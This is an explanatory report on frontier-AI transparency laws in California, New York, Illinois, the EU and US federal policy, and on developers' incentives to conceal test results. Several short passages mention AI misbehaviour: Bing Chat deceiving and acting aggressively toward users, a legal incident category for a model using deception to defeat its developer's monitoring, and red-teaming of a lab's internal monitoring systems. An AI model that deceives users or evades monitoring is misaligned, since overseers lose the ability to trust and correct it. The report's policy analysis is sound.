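# Mandatory transparency in AI development and the incentive to conceal

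## What is meant by transparency and concealment in AI development?

Transparency in AI development means that a company releases information to outsiders about how it builds, tests and uses its AI models. For most of the field's history, this was left to custom and choice. Since 2025, California, the European Union and a few other jurisdictions have imposed transparency mandates, which legally require developers of frontier models to release some of this information. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. US state laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

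A transparency mandate requires a company to disclose facts that may embarrass it, help its rivals or draw regulatory scrutiny. The company also largely decides which of those facts exist, because it chooses which tests to run and what to write down. This gives it an incentive to conceal, and a disclosure law can therefore change what information is produced in the first place.

### How a frontier model is made

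The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a model. They first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful content. In pre-training, they feed this material to a neural network, which is a very large set of numerical connections, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for the behaviour they want. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The whole computation, here called the training run, leaves behind a list of data sources, a count of computing operations, a set of training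 methods and saved copies of the model from intermediate points.

Evaluation means testing the model, typically by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains; some tests measure what the model can do, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Besides scores, an evaluation produces transcripts and details such as which version the testers used, how hard they tried and whether the safety filters were on. Those details matter a good deal. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such results beyond the specific settings of the test.

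Companies then use many models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. This internal deployment, often for writing code or helping to build the next model, produces usage logs, alerts from monitoring systems and sometimes incidents.

Claude Mythos Preview went through these steps in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs during training suggested unusually strong capabilities. Anthropic therefore held, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided to offer it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic published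 the card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began.

### Training details, evaluation results and safety decisions

The information that comes out of this process falls into three groups, and developers treat them very differently when no law compels them.

AI companies guard training details most closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, most of them on test results, but only a few paragraphs on training data. These describe a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the preceding pair of models, lists parameter count (the number of adjustable connections), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Unless the law requires disclosure, only the company's staff and people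 it chooses to let in can see these details.

Evaluation results reach a wider audience when a developer chooses to publish them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, after expert assessments and tests from the past few days, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the model had reached that level and described stronger protections. A government body without legal powers can run its own tests before release only if the developer agrees to give it access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

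A safety decision is the company's choice about what to do in view of the risks: train further, use internally, release, restrict or stop. For example, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview and published both the decision and its reasons. It added that its safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will manage severe risks, had not required the restriction. A reader with the framework and every test score therefore could not have predicted the decision, which is a good argument for treating decisions as a separate category of disclosure. Outsiders see only the company's own account in this case. The drafts, objections and messages behind a decision stay inside the company unless someone with authority asks for them.

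### The public, the regulator and the auditor

A developer can disclose the same fact to the public, to a government body with legal powers over the developer, or to an auditor, an outside body that checks the developer's claims using non-public evidence. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call public disclosure the gold standard for accountability, but caution that the public includes competitors and people who would use the information to get round the system. Some material is harmless to publish but useful only to people with technical training.

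A case from Anthropic shows how this works out in practice. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recount that David Rein, a staff member at the evaluation nonprofit METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor needs the exact method of attack in order to check that the repair holds. A regulator needs to know how serious the weakness was and whether the company fixed it. If the company published the method before the repair, it would be handing attackers instructions, although the public can safely learn that the exercise took place and roughly what came of it. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar split for most information about models in internal use:

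| Information | To the public | To regulators or trusted outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the developer's other models | After a short delay | First |
| Computing power devoted to internal use | A high-level summary | Detailed figures, in confidence |
| Tasks given to the model | Broad types, such as coding | The specific processes, and how far the model works unsupervised |
| Safeguards and monitoring | A general or redacted account | Full documents, by secure transfer |

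Another of their reasons for keeping the computing figures private is that a rival that sees a sudden shift of resources towards automated AI research may feel pressure to speed up its own.

Confidential disclosure also has drawbacks, because the public has to trust an intermediary that has its own interests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving auditors deep access, and also calls for them to disclose their financial ties and for rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions with evaluators, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over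 the full text of reports. Governments can also withhold information. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, from unnamed sources, that officials had told the US government's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models.

### Concealment, secrecy and honest omission

Strategic concealment is deliberately withholding, obscuring or not creating information because disclosing it would be against the company's interests. Withholding information for other reasons is not strategic concealment. The definition includes not creating information because a company can conceal a danger by taking care not to discover it.

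The plainest form of concealment is withholding a result. *Chatbot Arena*, a public ranking of models by users' votes, let a few favoured companies test several private versions of a model and submit only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries. Any measured score reflects both ability and luck, so the best of ten scores will tend to overstate a model's ability even when the ten versions are identical. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. The ranking's policy permitted this, and the scores affected prestige rather than safety. But luck can distort a safety result in the same way if a developer repeats the test until the model passes.

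A developer may instead publish the result in terms too vague to be useful. For example, "Expert testing found no significant increase in risk" omits how many experts took part, for how long and which version of the model they tested. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

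A developer may also skip the test or run it badly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways a company could understate dangerous capabilities: putting little effort into drawing them out, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model or one trained to refuse, or skipping the relevant test. These are possibilities, not proven cases. Such practices are awkward for a regulator because every number the company then publishes can still be true.

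A developer can similarly avoid creating written records. If managers settle a dispute over a launch by telephone and nobody takes minutes, an auditor who later asks for the documents will receive everything on file but find no record of the dispute. Another method is relocation, which means moving work to a place, legal entity, stage or model that the duty does not cover. For example, a developer that has to report only when it releases a model can keep its strongest one for internal use without reporting it.

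These forms of concealment differ in how much evidence they leave. When a developer withholds a test result, the result is still on a server, where investigators can subpoena it or a whistleblower can disclose it. But if nobody ran the test, there is no result to find, and a penalty for false statements does not apply.

Much secrecy is legitimate. Training methods are commercially valuable, a detailed description of a safeguard helps people defeat it, and transcripts of real conversations expose the users who wrote them. But a company with something to hide will give the same reasons. Cofone and Strandburg, writing mainly about software that makes decisions on matters such as hiring and credit, point out that those who resist disclosure claim trade secrecy rather than admit to poor work. Even sincere companies tend to overvalue secrecy, because they gain from keeping competitors out and do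 not bear the harm to everyone else.

One rough way to tell legitimate secrecy from concealment is to ask who is being kept out. Protecting a trade secret is a reason to keep a document from rivals, but a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor bound to confidentiality. It still carries some weight, since people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies fear evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. Another person, who knew of the labs' past dealings, said that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. In such cases, the test does not settle whether the secrecy is legitimate.

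Honest omission differs from concealment. It happens when people make mistakes, run out of time or fail to see that something matters. Anthropic, for example, corrected the Mythos Preview card the day after publishing it, removing a quotation that had come from another model and revising its summary of an outside group's findings. Other omissions are harder to judge. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. For weeks outsiders did not know whether Google had tested the model, and could not tell whether its report was late or being withheld. As a modest remedy, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators state which tests went unreported, what legal or strategic constraints limited publication, and who received the results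 and when. Others could then at least check the reasons given for an omission.

### From open publication to law

According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the code, models and methods for most leading AI systems were broadly available until about 2020, when developers became selective about what they released. The paper gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that was sometimes deceptive and aggressive towards its users in February 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what had happened.

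Voluntary promises partly filled the gap. Developers had taken to publishing system cards, which accompany a model and summarise its uses, limits and risks, and in 2023 companies promised the Biden administration that they would produce reports on all significant new public releases. In May 2024, sixteen organisations at a summit in Seoul went further. They undertook to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they carry them out, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They could withhold information where openness would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...", but even then they were to share the detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. The pledge already separated public from confidential disclosure, and it left each company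 to judge what was disproportionate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar promise in OpenAI's framework, to publish the scope of testing and the reasoning behind a deployment decision, with redactions where necessary to protect intellectual property or safety.

By the end of 2025 the practice had spread, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks that year. Legislators had also begun to make disclosure mandatory. In 2024 California passed a law on training data, AB 2013, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses alongside the wider disclosures required by the EU's AI Act. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment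 report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the bargain behind SB 53, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the power to check. At the federal level, the approach remains voluntary. In an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, leading developers pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but Reuters noted that the accord did not specify how the reviews should be done.

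Whether such duties make AI development safer depends on how developers respond. Developers may test more carefully, fix more problems and release less recklessly, but they may also run fewer tests, write less down or move the work elsewhere, which would leave less to disclose.

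## What must AI developers disclose by law today?

The main disclosure laws that bind frontier developers in December 2026 are California's and the European Union's. New York and Illinois have passed laws close to California's that take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its most demanding duties by another year. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The federal government relies on a voluntary accord with six companies, and the White House has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

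### California

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later modifications. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

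SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act does not require a company to disclose that it has found its chatbot giving bad medical advice or favouring some job applicants over others.

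Every large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of model weights (the trained numerical values that make up a model) and its handling of risks from internal deployment. The legislature set the topics but let each company decide the content. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and colleagues, notes that California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be as it puts the law into practice. A company must follow the framework it publishes, and failing to do so is itself a violation. This makes voluntary promises binding, but a company can reduce its risk of a breach by promising less.

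When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to mark the changes, so anyone who wants a full list of them must compare the two versions.

The transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Developers in both tiers must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. The Act sets no minimum detail for the summaries, so a developer can comply without saying how many times it ran a test or how hard it tried to draw out a dangerous ability.

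SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, excluding sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. The law therefore required no transparency report during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Members of the public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", a developer that made none during the reporting period has nothing to summarise. It must still follow its framework, which has to describe how it assesses these risks.

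Developers in both tiers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
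- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A developer has no duty to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has yet been harmed. When an event must be reported, the state's form has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. These reports are exempt from records requests. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, combined summary of them each year.

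Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The redaction clause includes no procedure for officials to inspect the original, so an investigator would have to use other legal powers.

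Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith does not count as misleading. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller ones also have to publish and report. For a large developer, the maximum per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, which may not be much of a deterrent.

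SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Employers may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. According to Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53. These protections could do a good deal to limit concealment, since staff may know about risks that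 nobody wrote down.

A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data. Since January 2026, it has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post documentation about the data used to train it, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. The requirement applies to systems released since 2022, including many far smaller than a frontier model.

### New York and Illinois

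Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which bring the act into line with California's SB 53. Much of their text matches SB 53 word for word, including the two thresholds, the ten framework topics and the definition of a critical safety incident.

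The largest difference for developers is how quickly they must report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by waiting for its own investigation to finish. New York also requires frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 lacks, and a developer needs the state's agreement to submit its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly.

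New York will also have a dedicated regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office naming their major owners and contact people, and they must share the cost of running it. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file. The office can also write rules and may consider requiring more reporting or publication, including information about what happened after an incident, so disclosure duties could grow without a new statute. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended Act contains no whistleblower section of its own.

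Illinois went further on verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

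The Illinois audit checks whether a company complied with the Act, not whether its AI is safe. The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure duties, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. A company that fully follows an undemanding framework would probably pass. The state agency and the Attorney General may also see less than the auditor, because the developer sends them the redacted report, and the copy they can request can also be redacted.

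Illinois otherwise combines New York's 72-hour deadline and registration duty with whistleblower rules modelled on California's. It also requires developers to provide their risk-assessment summaries in machine-readable form, which should make companies easier to compare. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, which preceded the final Act, sets the same penalties as New York and also applies them to a missed audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

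### The European Union

The EU's rules cover more models and give the regulator more information. Under the AI Act, safety duties apply to a general-purpose model offered in the EU if its training used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Developers can show compliance by following the detailed Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance by other means and, as Kodama and Chen note, may face more requests for information.

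Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation on their training methods, main design choices and computing power, and give it to the AI Office on request. There are exceptions for some open-source models.

Signatories to the Code's safety chapter also give the AI Office a Model Report when they put a model on the EU market. The report covers the model, its risk assessment and its safeguards. It must also justify the company's view that the remaining risk is acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed. Companies publish a summarised version only where necessary to assess or reduce severe risks, and may leave out commercially sensitive material.

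Incident reporting is also more demanding than in the American states. Signatories must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. The theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody is harmed. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and explain how they responded, which is far more than the short and plain statement California requires.

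The Code also covers how developers produce the evidence. They should bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. A developer that follows this advice cannot easily rush the evaluation and then report that it found no problems.

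The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
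| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | General-purpose models; safety duties from 10^25 operations |
| Disclosed to the public | Safety framework; transparency report | As California, with a more detailed framework | As California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Training-data summary; in some cases, summaries of the framework and Model Report |
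| Disclosed to authorities | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | As California, plus ownership and contact details | As New York, plus the redacted audit report | Framework, Model Report and incident reports; technical documentation on request |
| Timing of reports | Transparency report by deployment; framework changes within 30 days; internal-use summaries quarterly | As California | As California; audit yearly, published within 30 days | Model Report at market release |
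| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | As California | As California | Sensitive commercial and safety details in the public summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As New York, in the engrossed bill | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

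### The federal position

The nearest federal counterpart to these laws is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. It creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. None of the four layers involves disclosure to the public or to a government agency.

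The administration has since added dates. At a December 3 meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same day. This is much sooner than in Illinois, where audits begin in 2028, but the Illinois law specifies what the auditor may see and what the company must publish.

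The government can also review some models before their release. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for this (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), apparently in response to the hacking abilities of new models. Liu calls it the first federal review framework for frontier AI (*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, 2026). The federal testing centre had already begun signing voluntary testing agreements with developers that spring (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*).

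In Congress, the bill closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, which would address the main weakness of letting companies write their own frameworks. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed verification organisations would also continually assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

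Another House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), shares its name with a 2023 proposal that would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set standards for what developers publish about training data and algorithms. Both current bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless they pass first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A related draft from June went further on training. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would override for three years state laws on how companies build models, and that Trahan's office named AB 2013 as one of the laws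 affected.

On November 19 Trahan released a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that state laws "more protective" than the federal bill would survive under the outline. It is not clear who would decide which law is more protective. For example, if a federal law had stricter audits than Illinois's law but a later deadline for reporting incidents, either could be called more protective. The full text of the revision was still unpublished in late November.

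Earlier attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed or stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some conflicting state laws. None of these steps enacted a statute or removed a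 developer's duties under SB 53. A federal statute could remove those duties, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The industry's main argument for a single federal law is that fifty sets of state rules would be confusing and expensive. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. This concern is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker for frontier disclosure, because the three state laws share most of their wording and apply most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Other states could still add their own rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said at the same debate that he would reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies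 to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

The November elections have made a sweeping override less likely, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They also won full control of six more state governments, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster than Congress.

### Training details, evaluations and decisions

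The state frontier laws cover training details the least of the three kinds of information produced in making a model. A company has to count its computing operations to know whether the law applies, but it does not have to publish the count, the training methods or the data. AB 2013 and the EU's training-data summary cover only data. The EU's technical documentation also covers methods, but the company does not have to share it until the AI Office asks for it. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep training details private, but doing so makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a safety problem began in training.

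All three states require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and the EU requires a fuller account in confidence. Under the state laws, the developer still chooses the tests through its framework and writes the summary. It does not have to publish transcripts, failed attempts or the outside evaluator's own report. The ban on misleading statements limits how favorably a summary can present the model, but showing that a developer had broken it would require access to the underlying results.

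The laws require companies to disclose very little about how they reached a safety decision. A framework, written in advance, must describe the company's procedure for reviewing its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, SB 53 required it to publish any general restrictions on the model's use, but not its reasons for holding back a wider release. The EU requires the most. In its Model Report, a company must explain to the regulator why it went ahead and how it made that choice, but it does not have to hand over meeting minutes or name employees who objected.

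## Why might disclosure make AI development safer, and why require it?

A published risk assessment makes a model safer only if someone reads it and acts in a way that changes how the developer behaves. That person could be a customer, an investor, a regulator, an outside researcher, a rival, an employee or a judge, and each needs something different from the document.

### Who can act on a disclosure

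Customers and investors are the most familiar source of pressure on a developer. If it publishes worrying test results, customers can move to a rival and investors can sell their shares, so the developer loses money until it improves. But customers will switch only if they understand the results, can compare them with a rival's, and care enough about the difference. A software company choosing a coding model will care a lot about whether the model deletes files. It has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, since the company would bear little of the harm.

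Market pressure is therefore weakest when the victims neither buy the model nor own shares in its developer, as with most of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can meaningfully opt out of what a widely deployed AI system does to society. Investors would bear some of the loss through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but they cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that costs the public a hundred times the company's value is no worse for them than one that only bankrupts it.

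A regulator can protect people whom the market ignores. Officials can use disclosures to judge whether developers' precautions are adequate or new rules are needed, and to decide where to send a small number of investigators. But they need enough expertise to understand the material and the legal power to act on it. Under SB 53, for example, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for releasing a dangerous model in a way the framework allows.

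Outside researchers can find mistakes the developer missed. A biologist who reads that testers had two days with a model, or that it refused most of their questions, can point out that the test proves little. The California report stresses that outsiders are far more numerous and varied than any company's own testers, and have no commercial ties to the company. But outsiders need detailed results, and often permission to run their own tests. Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this research.

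Disclosure lets developers copy rivals' better safeguards. The California report says this could lead to a "race to the top", in which any developer that falls behind on safety stands out. Copying requires specific details and some check that the safeguard exists, or rivals may copy only the wording. Disclosure could also lower standards, because a developer that learns a competitor skipped an expensive test without losing customers may skip it too.

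Disclosure gives employees public commitments to hold their managers to. An engineer who thinks a launch is reckless has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised not to launch under those conditions. Before SB 53 passed, the California report warned that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not break any law, so many whistleblower rules would not protect someone who reported it. SB 53 largely closed that gap by making a breach of the published framework a violation. The promise still has to be concrete, because an employee can do little with a commitment to take "appropriate measures".

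Finally, disclosure gives courts a standard of care. After an accident, a judge or jury may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable precautions, and published frameworks show what other companies were doing at the time. People can sue over an injury without having bought the product, so lawsuits can help some of the victims whom customers and investors overlook. But they must be able to trace the injury to the model, the developer must be able to pay, and the harm has already happened. Litigation eventually exposed what tobacco companies knew about smoking, but only after smokers had been falling ill for decades. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to payments that the California report puts at $200 billion or more over 25 years.

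### Why firms might disclose without a law

A safe developer would seem to have good reason to publish its results voluntarily. Economists extended this idea to conclude that, under certain conditions, nearly every firm will disclose, including those with bad results.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Each box could hold from zero to 100 apples, and the seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

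The same logic works with several firms. Suppose four developers have tested their models and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30 for safety. Outsiders know the four scores but not which developer got which, and they reward each developer according to the score they believe it has. Publishing is free, and nobody can lie.

If all four stay silent, outsiders treat each as average, which is 60. The developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing, so they do. Outsiders now know that the two silent developers average 40, so the one with 50 publishes as well. Only the developer with 30 is still silent, and outsiders can now infer its score. This process is called unravelling. In general, a developer with score *s* publishes if *s* − *c* > *m*, where *c* is the cost of publishing and *m* is the average score that outsiders attribute to silent developers. Each time a better developer publishes, *m* falls, which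 gives the next one a reason to publish too.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

If unravelling worked this well in practice, a transparency mandate would be redundant. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, ask why industries would then spend money fighting mandates. American car dealers lobbied against inspection and disclosure rules for used cars in 1976, restaurants opposed posting hygiene grades in Los Angeles in 1998, and hospitals opposed compulsory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. AI developers did not disclose everything voluntarily either. In a 2024 index cited in the California report, 14 major developers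 averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

### Why some firms stay silent

Publishing usually takes staff time, and it can help competitors or attackers. Suppose this reduces each of the four developers' scores by the equivalent of 15 points. The developer with 90 still publishes, because it ends up with 75 instead of the 60 it would get by staying silent. The silent group then averages 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too and ends up with 55. The remaining two average 40. Publishing would leave the developer with 50 only 35 points, so it stays silent, and so does the one with 30.

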